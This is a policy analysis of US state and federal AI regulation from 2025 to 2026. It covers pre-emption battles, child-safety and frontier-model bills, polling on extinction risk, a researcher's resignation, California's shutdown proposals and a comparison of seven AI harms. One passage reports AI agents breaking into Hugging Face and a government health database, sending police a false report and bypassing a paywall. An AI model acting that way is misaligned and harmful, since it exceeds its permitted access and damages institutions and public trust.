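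House leaders tried again to block state AI laws in November 2025, this time through the defence bill, which sponsors of unpopular measures often use because Congress passes one every year (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). Thirty-six attorneys general wrote in opposition (National Association of Attorneys General, *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*, 2025). They warned of scams, chatbots' "delusional" output and inappropriate conversations with children (JURIST, *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation*, 2025). Congress left the moratorium out of the final bill.

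On 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so Trump directed federal officials to put pressure on the states. The full text is in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Among other things, Trump told:

- the Justice Department to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court;
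- the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and withhold some broadband money from states that had them;
- the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, which would override conflicting state laws.

Trump also asked two advisers to draft a law for Congress that would override state AI laws. He told them not to propose overriding state laws on child safety, data centres or a state's own purchase and use of AI. These exceptions limited only what the advisers could recommend to Congress, so the task force could still sue over a child-safety law, and the Commerce Department could still put one on its list.

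Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination was the only state law that Trump singled out in his order. He claimed that it might force AI models "to produce false results" to avoid treating protected groups differently. The worry is that a developer might distort accurate predictions that differ between groups to escape liability. But the law required reasonable care and did not prescribe any output. A hiring tool trained on a biased manager's past decisions may also be inaccurate already, in which case correcting it makes its results more accurate. Colorado began retreating from the law before Trump returned to office, so his order probably contributed little to its repeal.

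The planned disclosure standard threatened SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The December list of exemptions left out performers' likenesses, which Cruz had been willing to exempt in June.

Brian McGinnis, a privacy lawyer, expected the order to push states towards "narrower, harm-based bills" and doubted it would stop them from regulating companion chatbots. "Who's against giving kids more protection online?" he asked in the ABA Journal's *Just like a bad suitor, AI personalities can be dangerous*.

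### A child-safety bill that the White House opposed

In early 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House of Representatives, sponsored HB 286, which combined safety disclosures by large AI developers with protections for children. The bill also included civil penalties and protections for whistleblowers, according to KUER (2026), a Utah public radio station.

The White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs replied with a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), saying it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and calling it "unfixable". Michael McKell, the bill's sponsor in the state Senate, told reporters that the White House had raised national security concerns but did not explain them.

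Two weeks later HB 286 had stalled, while Utah bills on sexual deepfakes and on chatbots that simulate relationships were still advancing (Cabrera 2026, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill*). This is a better comparison than most because the same legislature was considering all of the bills in the same session. Mentioning children was evidently not enough to keep a bill from stalling if it also put duties on the companies that build the most powerful models.

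More than 50 Republican state legislators from 22 states protested to Trump in March. They cited the child-safety language in his order, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). White House officials still later pressed legislators in other Republican states to change AI bills, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports.

### Federal rules in exchange for state powers

By 2026 supporters of pre-emption had begun to offer federal rules to replace the state laws they wanted to block. The White House published its recommendations to Congress on 20 March. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Administration Releases National AI Policy Framework* lists seven parts, with child protection first and none devoted to discrimination or catastrophic risk. Blackburn's rival draft went further for children and would have let states keep child-safety laws stronger than the federal ones,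 according to Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework*.

In June Blackburn was preparing a package with the White House under which Congress would pass the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act and a law on app stores, and in return would override some state laws. Mitchell (2026), in *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats*, reported that a White House briefing for child-safety groups had included overriding state rules on age checks, parental consent and children's use of chatbots. A White House official said the White House had taken no position on these ideas. But a federal child-protection law that broad could have displaced much of what bereaved parents had won in the states.

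Some child-safety groups withheld their support until they could see the wording. Meta had reportedly dropped its opposition, partly because the package would override state laws and partly because the app-store law could move some responsibility for children's safety to Apple and Google. One mother whose child had died by suicide told Mitchell it was "devastating" that the White House had not included parents like her in the talks.

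Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a different draft bill, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June. It would stop states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". In return, federal law would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The draft also included audits of the leading companies every six months, which California had cut from SB 53. A year earlier Trahan had attacked the moratorium as "blanket immunity" for technology companies, so the federal duties seem to have influenced her position.

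They did not satisfy many others. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported opposition from unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Within two weeks, 203 legislators from 42 states had signed a letter against the draft, according to *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026), from the office of State Sen. Michael Moore.

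The table compares how four of these texts would have treated state laws written specifically for AI. The two moratorium texts gave more protection to general laws, such as ordinary fraud statutes.

| | House moratorium, May 2025 | Blackburn–Cruz deal, June 2025 | Trump's instructions for a federal law, December 2025 | Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Child safety** | Exempt if criminal | Named, with burden test | Named | Rules on use stay |
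| **Likeness** | Exempt if criminal | Named, with burden test | Not named | Rules on use stay |
| **Fraud** | Exempt if criminal | Deceptive practices named, with burden test | Not named | Rules on use stay |
| **Discrimination** | Not named | Not named | Not named; Colorado's law criticised | Rules on use stay |
| **Catastrophic risk** | Not named | Not named | Not named | Rules on development blocked; federal duties instead |

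The last column depends on a distinction between using AI and developing it, which judges might find hard to apply. For example, Adam's Law requires companies to assess a chatbot's risks to children before release. A company could call that a rule about development.

In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would offer stronger federal protections in exchange for overriding state AI laws. The draft would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Gold (2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*) called the bill the most likely route to action that year but reported that senators disagreed about how far it should go. States continued to pass AI laws during the negotiations.

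### Why children and singers got exemptions

Fear of voters explains part of the pattern. Republican governors publicly opposed their own party's leaders over the moratorium, and a conservative leader told Mitchell that Democrats would campaign as the "pro-family" party if Republicans failed to act. The White House may also have stressed child safety to win support for pre-emption. *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, considers both explanations for the March recommendations and doesn't choose between them.

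An organised group with one well-placed senator can apparently do better than a larger group without one. Performers won their exemption less because of their numbers than because some of them live in Nashville, which Blackburn represents, and Cruz needed her vote. In December, when Trump could act without her vote, likeness was dropped from the list of exemptions. It returned in 2026, when the White House again needed votes in Congress.

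The exempted laws were also easy for AI companies to accept. Child sexual abuse material was already illegal everywhere. YouTube and Google supported the NO FAKES Act, which protects platforms from liability if they remove unauthorised copies. Laws on biased AI burden far more businesses, and those businesses had more reason to resist exempting such laws. That could explain why civil-rights groups were treated poorly, even if legislators did not consider them weak.

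Cruz's exemptions covered only some of the opposition's causes, but they did not divide it. The children's groups and songwriters could have taken the compromise and left the civil-rights groups to fight alone, but they doubted that the exemptions would work. Arnold and Bullock's analysis, published the same evening as the deal, gave them good reason to doubt this. Blackburn's 2026 package was better designed to split the opposition, because it offered children's groups federal laws that some had wanted for years.

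Pre-empting state laws with a single federal rule makes more sense for catastrophic risk than for chatbots, for a practical reason that has little to do with political weakness. A company can follow New York's chatbot rules for New York users alone, but it trains a model once for the whole country and can't satisfy 50 conflicting rules about how to train it. The 2026 drafts also offered more than the states had enacted, including the audits and the power to block a release.

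## Can a catastrophe that has not happened gather a mass public?

In early June 2026, more than a quarter of American voters said in a poll that AI was likely to cause human extinction, but nearly all of them ranked other issues higher. Three months later, a researcher's resignation from Anthropic drew more than 100 million views, and a governor who had earlier vetoed a kill switch asked officials to design one. By October, most Americans thought AI was developing too fast. But in early December, California still had no power to shut down a dangerous model. The clearest votes against AI had been about data centres.

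### Why campaigners expected no public

In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener argued that societies neglect rare catastrophes because they can't learn from them. People judge a danger by the examples they remember, and there has been no AI catastrophe to remember. Their concern also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of lives at stake.

Some campaigners concluded that they should talk about something other than catastrophe. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Respondents saw four messages at a time and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about extinction came last. Online searches for "AI regulation" had also stayed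 near zero through years of warnings from famous scientists, until August 2025, when the press reported teenagers' suicides.

The test only ranks messages against each other, so the extinction messages may have moved some people even though they came last. Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, which wants more public pressure for AI rules, so the result was unwelcome to people who shared its worries about catastrophe.

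### Widespread worry, low priority

Polls from before the summer of 2026 are mostly consistent with this. In December 2025, AP-NORC (2025) asked 1,146 adults to name the five most important problems for the government to work on. Economic issues, immigration, personal finance and health care came top. By the spring of 2026, AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue over the past year, but only to 29th out of 39, according to a survey reported by Gizmodo.

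In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) described a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction and 6 per cent named AI as one of their two top issues. Only about 2 per cent did both, since 25 per cent thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. The other 4 per cent who named AI must have had something else in mind, perhaps jobs.

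Some people who told the pollster they expect the end of humanity, yet worry more about health care, may not hold that expectation very firmly. Others may believe it but see nothing a government could do, in which case ranking the issue low is fairly sensible. A frightening incident might persuade the first group, while the second would need a plausible policy.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

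Critics of the catastrophe groups have long said that warnings about existential risk distract from AI's immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, five about AI's benefits, or, in the control group, none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, or how likely and how serious those outcomes were.

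Headlines about AI causing human extinction slightly raised participants' rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms. Participants thought these harms were more likely than extinction, whichever headlines they had read.

In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses. In the larger third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily be chance. Any distraction effect is therefore too small or too inconsistent for these experiments to establish.

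The study is good evidence about readers, but the critics were also complaining about institutions. A person can rate two dangers highly without having to choose between them, but a legislative committee can hold only a limited number of hearings and a foundation has limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, makes this point about the study.

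### The resignation

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and that month more than 1,000 employees of AI companies called for ways to pace development. The biggest shift in public attention came later, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X on 8 September. He wrote that the companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself.

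Coxon's former colleagues made him hard to dismiss. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree" and published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". Sam Altman and Elon Musk also endorsed pacing. But the blogger paddo complained in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) that Amodei's plan was still to keep building.

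Johnston reports that the posts had 173 million views by 25 September. X counts displays rather than people, and many viewers live outside the United States, so the figure is weak evidence about American voters. Johnston also cites a finding by the polling firm Blue Rose Research that AI's importance to the public had risen more in a week than in the previous year. That is better evidence, but the rise started from a low level.

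Later polls show plenty of concern:

| Published | Finding | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| **16 September** | Half of voters say AI is moving too fast | Gold (2026), *The public wants a say in AI development* |
| **22 September** | Nearly two-thirds of voters want government regulation of AI | Rasmussen Reports, *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* |
| **7 October** | Most voters say Trump's administration and Congress don't take AI's risks seriously enough | Political Wire, *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) |
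| **8 October** | 64% of Americans say AI is developing too fast | Bull (2026), *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* |

The first and last rows can't show a 14-point rise in three weeks, because they come from different polls, one of voters and one of Americans in general. None of the four findings measures how much priority people give AI, which had been low. On 29 October, Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that the economy, health care and the war with Iran led voters' priorities.

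### Victims or warnings?

The break-ins had real victims. In November, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits listed some of the incidents in their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Besides the July attack, AI agents had tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and had gotten into an Australian government health database. One sent Philadelphia's police a false report, and another bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts.

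Nearly all the victims on that list are institutions. A hacked library can fix its security and seek compensation, but there is no photograph of a lost relative to show at a press conference. None of the incidents killed anyone, and campaigners had no equivalent of Maria Raine to bring to a hearing.

The break-ins mattered more as warnings. They showed that an AI system could act outside its developer's control, which is one part of the catastrophe scenario. The claim that such a system could kill thousands of people still rests on argument and forecasts.

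Coxon, the person the public came to know, was a witness rather than a victim. He could talk about giving up a job and explain why a break-in at a software company should worry anyone else. A witness like him may be the closest thing to an identifiable victim that a future catastrophe can have. His position is weaker than a bereaved parent's because he can't sue over an injury he hasn't suffered, and opponents can dispute his forecasts in a way they would never dispute a parent's grief.

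### What California did next

Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned. Legislators had passed them before he posted anything, so the resignation can't explain them. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both and that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them, arguing that California was creating its own auditing rules while national and international standards were still developing.

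The later measures did respond to the alarm. Kuang writes that Newsom's September order came after growing public fear of catastrophe. Officials published their recommendations on 18 November, with advice from four outside experts, and the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises them. Much of this is still only advice:

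| Measure | What it does | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| **SB 813**, signed 9 September | Sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems | Organisations that seek the designation |
| **AB 1405**, signed 9 September | Creates a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered people from certain audits after that | Auditors |
| **Executive order**, 18 September | Speeds up work on both laws and asks for recommendations | State officials |
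| **Recommendations**, 18 November | Propose state safety standards, compulsory outside testing, emergency shutdown and a possible cap on self-improving AI | Nobody |
| **Second executive order**, planned for the week of 7 December | Would let agencies prepare for laws not yet passed | State officials, if issued |

The two statutes establish who may check AI systems but leave open whether a frontier developer must submit to a check. In November the governor's office still described compulsory outside oversight as a new proposal.

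Some of the recommendations go further than SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required companies to be able to shut a model down, while the new proposal would let the state order them to do it. Officials also want the power to cap "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. AI Special Session, a grassroots campaign, quotes this line from the report: "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." The campaign wants a cap now and asks supporters to make three phone calls to their officials.

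Newsom had hoped for a special session of the legislature, where new laws could take effect immediately. In late November he said he was "ready to go" but needed legislative leaders to agree, according to Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026). By 1 December the decision on a session seemed likely to fall to Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes over in January and has promised to put "real shutdown authority into the law". Wolffe reports that, according to Newsom, four legislators have drafted bills from the recommendations. Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill to pace AI development, and Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed one on safety standards and compulsory evaluations.

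In Washington, the alarm led to Senate talks but no law. Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX", though he has also said he is open to more guardrails, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026).

### A lawsuit without a catastrophe

On 12 November four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. The plaintiffs were Public Citizen, a consumer group; the Heat Initiative, which campaigns on children's safety online; the Alliance for Secure AI, which is concerned with the most powerful systems; and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. The lawsuit is the clearest case so far of the two camps acting together.

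The nonprofits sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, a broad consumer statute that lets courts stop unlawful business practices. The practices they call unlawful include building AI that improves itself and developing superintelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Much of their evidence comes from the defendants, including Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" and a stock-market filing in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

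The nonprofits also have to show that they were harmed, because since 2004 private parties have been able to sue under this statute only if they have lost money or property themselves. Nobody has yet lost anything in an AI catastrophe, so the nonprofits claim they were injured by having to divert staff and money from other work to deal with the danger. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar claim from a doctors' association in 2023, so the argument isn't far-fetched.

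Getting a judge to halt an industry would be harder. The companies will presumably argue that a general consumer law can't justify such a broad order, especially while legislators are drafting bills on the same subject. A narrower order, such as one on testing agents with internet access, would be easier to defend. No defendant had filed a response when the suit was reported.

Slowing AI development can also conflict with consumers' interests. In September another group of plaintiffs sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business for allegedly agreeing to slow down. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the suit as an antitrust claim that a slowdown could harm paying subscribers. Some of these companies are also being sued for racing to develop AI.

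### Data centres

Opposition to data centres doesn't depend on a forecast, because they are built near people's homes and opponents already blame them for higher electricity bills, water use and dirty air. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports a Gallup poll from May, well before Coxon, in which seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area and 48 per cent were strongly opposed.

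These voters could also vote on data centres directly. CNBC counted 41 local measures in ten states on 3 November, and voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argues that the same anger helped Democrats win seats, though the party had such a strong year that this effect is hard to separate from other causes.

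People who fear superintelligence have a reason to welcome these votes, because frontier models need enormous amounts of computing. But their alliance with local residents is fragile. Keeping out a data centre solves a town's problem even if the company builds in the next county, where it can train the same model. A company might also win over residents by paying for its own power supply, which would do nothing to prevent loss of control over AI.

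### The sceptics' case

The June poll had already found 27 per cent expecting extinction, so the September coverage did not create that belief, though it may have briefly made people pay attention to it. Some sceptics see September as a media surge, because Coxon's posts led to weeks of coverage, the companies' leaders joined in, and pollsters asked about AI while it was on the front page. Gallup's list of priorities in late October is consistent with that view.

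Others see a paid influence campaign by the safety groups. Accounts close to the industry spread that accusation in September, but Johnston found that commentators with no known industry ties did too, including a few on the left who regard safety fears as hype. Money can help explain how a message spreads, but not why Anthropic's own staff agreed with someone who had just denounced their employer.

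The most persuasive objection is that people are angry at AI companies in general. In the survey Gizmodo reported, 64 per cent thought the country was "rigged for the elite". In 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues similarly found that people on lower incomes worried more about AI and seemed to treat it as one of several forces making life less secure. If that is right, many of those who say AI is moving too fast are thinking about their jobs and their bills. Voters' reasons for wanting a law affect which law will satisfy them. Cheaper electricity or a tax on AI profits might be enough, which would leave few people defending emergency shutdown powers.

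The issue also had not become tied to party loyalties, which can sustain a cause between crises. In mid-September, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that voters trusted Republicans slightly more on AI. A week later, Rasmussen Reports found a significant advantage for Democrats.

### How to tell if it lasts

The simplest test would be to repeat the June poll with the same wording in mid-2027, preferably after some months without a major incident. If the share naming AI as a top-two issue is still well above 6 per cent, the concern has lasted longer than the news coverage. The 2 per cent who both expected extinction and gave AI priority are the better group to watch, because growth there couldn't come from anger about electricity bills alone.

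Membership and attendance would be stronger evidence of a mass public than poll answers. If a group campaigning on catastrophic AI risk signed up tens of thousands of dues-paying members, or filled hearings in Sacramento month after month, it would have the kind of public that such groups lacked in 2024.

California's next legislature, due to be sworn in on 7 December, will be another test. Industry will have time to lobby on the shutdown and testing bills, and the September headlines will be months old by the final votes. If legislators expect voters to remember, they will find it harder to replace a duty to pass an outside test with a duty to publish a report, which is roughly what happened between SB 1047 and SB 53.

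## Do constituency size, identifiable victims or funding explain the record?

None of the three explains the record alone. Harms with named victims mostly drew stronger laws than harms without them, but fraud is an exception. Performers, a small and organised group, did better than several much larger groups. Funding is hard to compare across harms because nobody has published what most campaigns spent. These conclusions come from only seven cases, and coding one differently can change the answer.

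### Counting the laws

States enacted 99 AI laws in 2024 and 144 in 2025, according to MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*. MultiState, which tracks bills for its clients, uses a broad definition that includes driverless vehicles and study groups. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) gives a higher count for 2025 from New York University, and the Consumer Federation of America (2025) had counted 219 by September 2025.

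| Period | Tracker | AI laws | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2024** | MultiState | 99 | None given |
| **2025** | MultiState | 144 | 67 on deepfakes; 28 with duties for private companies |
| **2025** | Brennen | 159 | 37 more on data centres |
| **2025, to September** | Consumer Federation of America | 219 | 136 in states that Trump won in 2024 |
| **2026, to 1 July** | Brennen | 109 | 14 on chatbots; at least 6 on health insurers; 28 more on data centres |

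The National Conference of State Legislatures keeps another widely used database. Its count of bills aimed at the private sector rose from 86 in 2023 to 589 in 2025, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026). But the count is of bills introduced, and most bills don't become law.

Counts of enacted laws are a poor measure of protection. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) counts SB 53 the same as a bill that extended a Utah act treating fraud committed with AI as fraud. Only 26 of the 136 laws it had found by November put specific duties on private companies that develop or use AI. According to UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*, California isn't among the ten states that enacted the most AI laws over five years, though it passed many of the strongest. ETO's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* analyses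 147 AI-related laws from January 2020 to March 2025, but most came from annual defence acts and concerned national security, and all of them predate the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

Trackers can also contradict each other. Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) write in *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* that their earlier analysis of 2025 bills found that none on non-consensual sexual images had become law. MultiState counted dozens of deepfake laws that year, including a Texas law that requires sites to remove sexual deepfakes within 72 hours. The difference may come from timing or from how each tracker classifies bills, but the first finding alone would suggest that victims of sexual deepfakes gained no new state laws in 2025.

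### Comparing seven harms

A comparison of the harms needs a measure of each law's strength and rules for the possible causes. Almost every harm has some group with members or clients, so that test of organisation doesn't separate the cases. The table uses a stricter one:

- A constituency is organised if many of the people exposed to the harm belong to a group that campaigned on it.
- A harm has named victims if campaigners or legislators named someone while a law was under debate. "Few" means that such people existed but had little part in passing the law.
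- Money means recorded spending by the law's supporters.
- Opposition is strong if the industries that would pay mostly fought the law together. It is divided if a major company subject to the law endorsed it, and weak if most companies accepted it or no campaign against it is on record.
- The law's strength is the score of the highest-scoring American law on that harm. A law gets one point for each of four things: it adds a duty or ban that goes beyond disclosure, injured people can sue, it was in force on 5 December 2026, and it is federal or at least ten states have similar laws.

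A question mark shows a doubtful cell.

| Harm | Constituency | Named victims | Supporters' money | Opposition | Law (0–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harm to children from chatbots** | Large, unorganised | Yes | About $240,000 on California lobbying in 2025? | Divided | 4 |
| **Sexual deepfakes** | Large, unorganised | Yes | Unknown | Weak | 4 |
| **Fraud** | Large, organised? | Yes | Unknown | Weak? | 1? |
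| **Bias** | Large, unorganised | Few? | Unknown | Strong | 2 |
| **Performers' likeness** | Small, organised | Few | Unknown | Weak | 3 |
| **Automated management** | Large, organised | None found | Unknown | Strong | 1? |
| **Catastrophe** | Everyone, unorganised | None | $332,000 on California lobbying in 2025; about $44 million on the 2026 elections? | Divided | 1? |

The chatbot score is based on SB 243, California's 2025 law, because most of the duties in Adam's Law don't begin until July 2027. The sexual deepfake score is based on California's right to sue, because the federal act doesn't give victims one. Likeness gets three points for Tennessee's ELVIS Act, but not the fourth, because too few states have passed similar laws.

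Illinois's law on biased AI gets two points because it is in force and lets people sue, but it adds little to the state's older ban on discrimination. Broad bias laws suffered what Brennen calls a "near total collapse" in 2026, but narrower ones did not. Epstein Becker Green's *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap-Up* (2026) notes that some new laws impose duties to prevent discrimination. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that California's legislature also passed a bill requiring developers of clinical software to make reasonable efforts against biased results.

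The score for automated management understates what unions won in California. Tobey and colleagues write that SB 947 is the only ban in any state on disciplining or dismissing workers by software alone. It also has terms that the governor's summary left out. When an employer relies mainly on software, a human must corroborate the result. The worker must then receive a notice and can ask which of their data the employer used. But SB 947 was not yet in force in early December.

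SB 53 gets one point for being in force. It could get a second for making companies follow the safety plans they publish, although the companies write those plans themselves. Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which requires yearly outside audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026).

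The scores only rank the laws, so a law with four points isn't twice as strong as one with two. The scale doesn't measure the size of penalties or whether anyone enforces them.

### Three pairs

Witnesses told Congress their stories about both sexual deepfakes and fraud, yet the laws score 4 and 1 respectively, so named victims were not enough to produce a strong new law. Constituency size doesn't explain the gap either, because older Americans are numerous and have AARP, while the deepfake victims had no comparable organisation. The type of harm may explain it, since the best-known witnesses on voice cloning had lost no money, whereas the girls in the deepfake cases had suffered a real injury. But if we decide which victims count after seeing the outcome, no outcome could disprove the theory that victims drive legislation.

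The comparison between bias and likeness laws best supports Olson's theory. Job applicants vastly outnumber performers, but performers had a union and got the stronger law. However, record labels also backed the performers, while employers, banks and insurers fought the broad bias laws. Comparing performers with workers under automated management helps separate the effect of organisation from that of industry opposition, since both groups have unions. California's labour federation is far larger than SAG-AFTRA but won a weaker law against stronger opposition. Organisation seems to help most when industry is willing to settle.

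Chatbot harms and catastrophic risks are the best-matched pair for comparison. Newsom signed California's first law on each within two weeks in 2025, many of the same companies lobbied on both, and the opposition to each was divided. The chatbot debate involved two people who had died, Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer, while the deaths in the catastrophe debate were forecasts. The chatbot law scores 4 and the catastrophe law scores 1, as the identifiable-victims theory predicts.

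Chatbot laws and frontier laws also fared differently outside California. Brennen counts 14 states with new laws on companion chatbots or similar systems in 2026, eight fully controlled by Republicans and six by Democrats. Frontier laws passed only in Democratic states. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left*, a critical account, reports that Encode and the Secure AI Project hired lobbyists in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee, where legislators introduced bills requiring published safety plans. By July, Illinois was the only state about to enact a frontier law that year. Nebraska had passed a chatbot law in the same session.

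Still, the two causes differ in other ways besides the deaths. The White House had told states that it would spare child-safety laws, but it fought Utah's frontier bill. Children also attract sympathy whether or not anyone can name a victim. A legislature can require a chatbot to refer a suicidal teenager to a helpline, but nobody has an equally simple remedy for loss of control over AI.

This section has no paired comparison for funding, because lobbying reports rarely divide spending by harm and most of the catastrophe campaign's election money came after SB 53 had passed. The record in the three Republican states suggests that hiring lobbyists wasn't enough. National totals don't help much either. Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) cites Public Citizen's finding that the number of lobbyists working on AI rose by 168 per cent between 2022 and 2025. States passed more AI laws in 2025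 than in 2024, but companies may have hired those lobbyists because they expected the laws.

### Rival explanations

Where industry strongly opposed safeguards, no harm has a law that scores above 2. Where opposition was weak, two of the three harms score 3 or 4, and fraud is again the exception. Opposition is an imperfect measure of cost to industry because legislators often weaken a bill until companies stop fighting it. According to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, including its audits, after opposing similar earlier efforts. The company described the bill as a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set a standard for the national market. A company may accept a costly rule if it expects its competitors to bear the cost too.

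Who a law targets matters as much as what it costs. The CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, wants laws to hold "appropriate actors accountable for harmful conduct" and warns against broad liability for developers. Most deepfake laws punish the person who makes or shares the image, so they mainly burden people who have no lobbyists.

Some industries even want regulation. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff) describes a 2019 Idaho law that opened pretrial risk-scoring tools to public inspection. A trade group for bail insurers helped draft it, because software that leads courts to release more defendants before trial threatens the insurers' business. Record labels had a similar reason to back the ELVIS Act.

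**Ease of extending existing law.** Existing law can help or hinder new safeguards. Tennessee already protected names and likenesses, so adding voices was simple. But legislators had little reason to do more about fraud, which was already a crime. Because this explanation fits both a strong law and a weak one, it needs a further condition. Perhaps existing law helps when it has an obvious gap and hinders when it seems complete.

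The two highest scores went to causes with support from both parties, while bias laws often split the parties. Jacobson and colleagues found that how legislators described a problem affected the vote. Idaho's bill first required proof that the tools were free of bias. Its sponsor dropped that requirement and argued for transparency instead, and the bill passed unanimously. In Illinois, a 2019 law requiring employers to notify applicants when AI reviewed their video interviews drew support from both parties, but an amendment two years later on reporting applicants' race lost the support of a small group of Republicans.

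But agreement may result from weakening a bill rather than cause its success. It also isn't always necessary. In 2021, Colorado Democrats passed a law on biased insurance pricing over united Republican opposition. Twelve civil-rights, consumer and economic-justice groups testified for it, while ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce testified against it or asked for major changes. The industry lost despite its usual advantages, although the law relied on insurers to test themselves.

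**Clarity of the forbidden act** may explain why some harms drew binding law and others did not. Publishing a fake nude of a classmate or selling a song in someone else's voice is easy to define, while unfairness that appears only in statistics is harder. This explanation predicts four or five of the seven scores. It does not predict the score for fraud, which is easy to define, or for chatbots, where legislators have had to write rules about flattery and emotional dependence, which are harder to define.

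Fraud laws achieve little partly because foreign gangs are hard to prosecute from the United States. That doesn't explain the weak laws on bias or automated management, because the employers are in the country and easy to find.

### What researchers have measured

Researchers have mostly measured parts of influence, such as who testifies or whose wording appears in a bill, without showing what a law would have contained otherwise.

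Jacobson and colleagues emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices answered, none in California or Texas. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did as sources of advice on AI, but the two parties were about equally willing to consult academics on its ethical and social effects. The survey is small and predates ChatGPT, so it is better evidence about how party divisions began than about the fights of 2025 and 2026.

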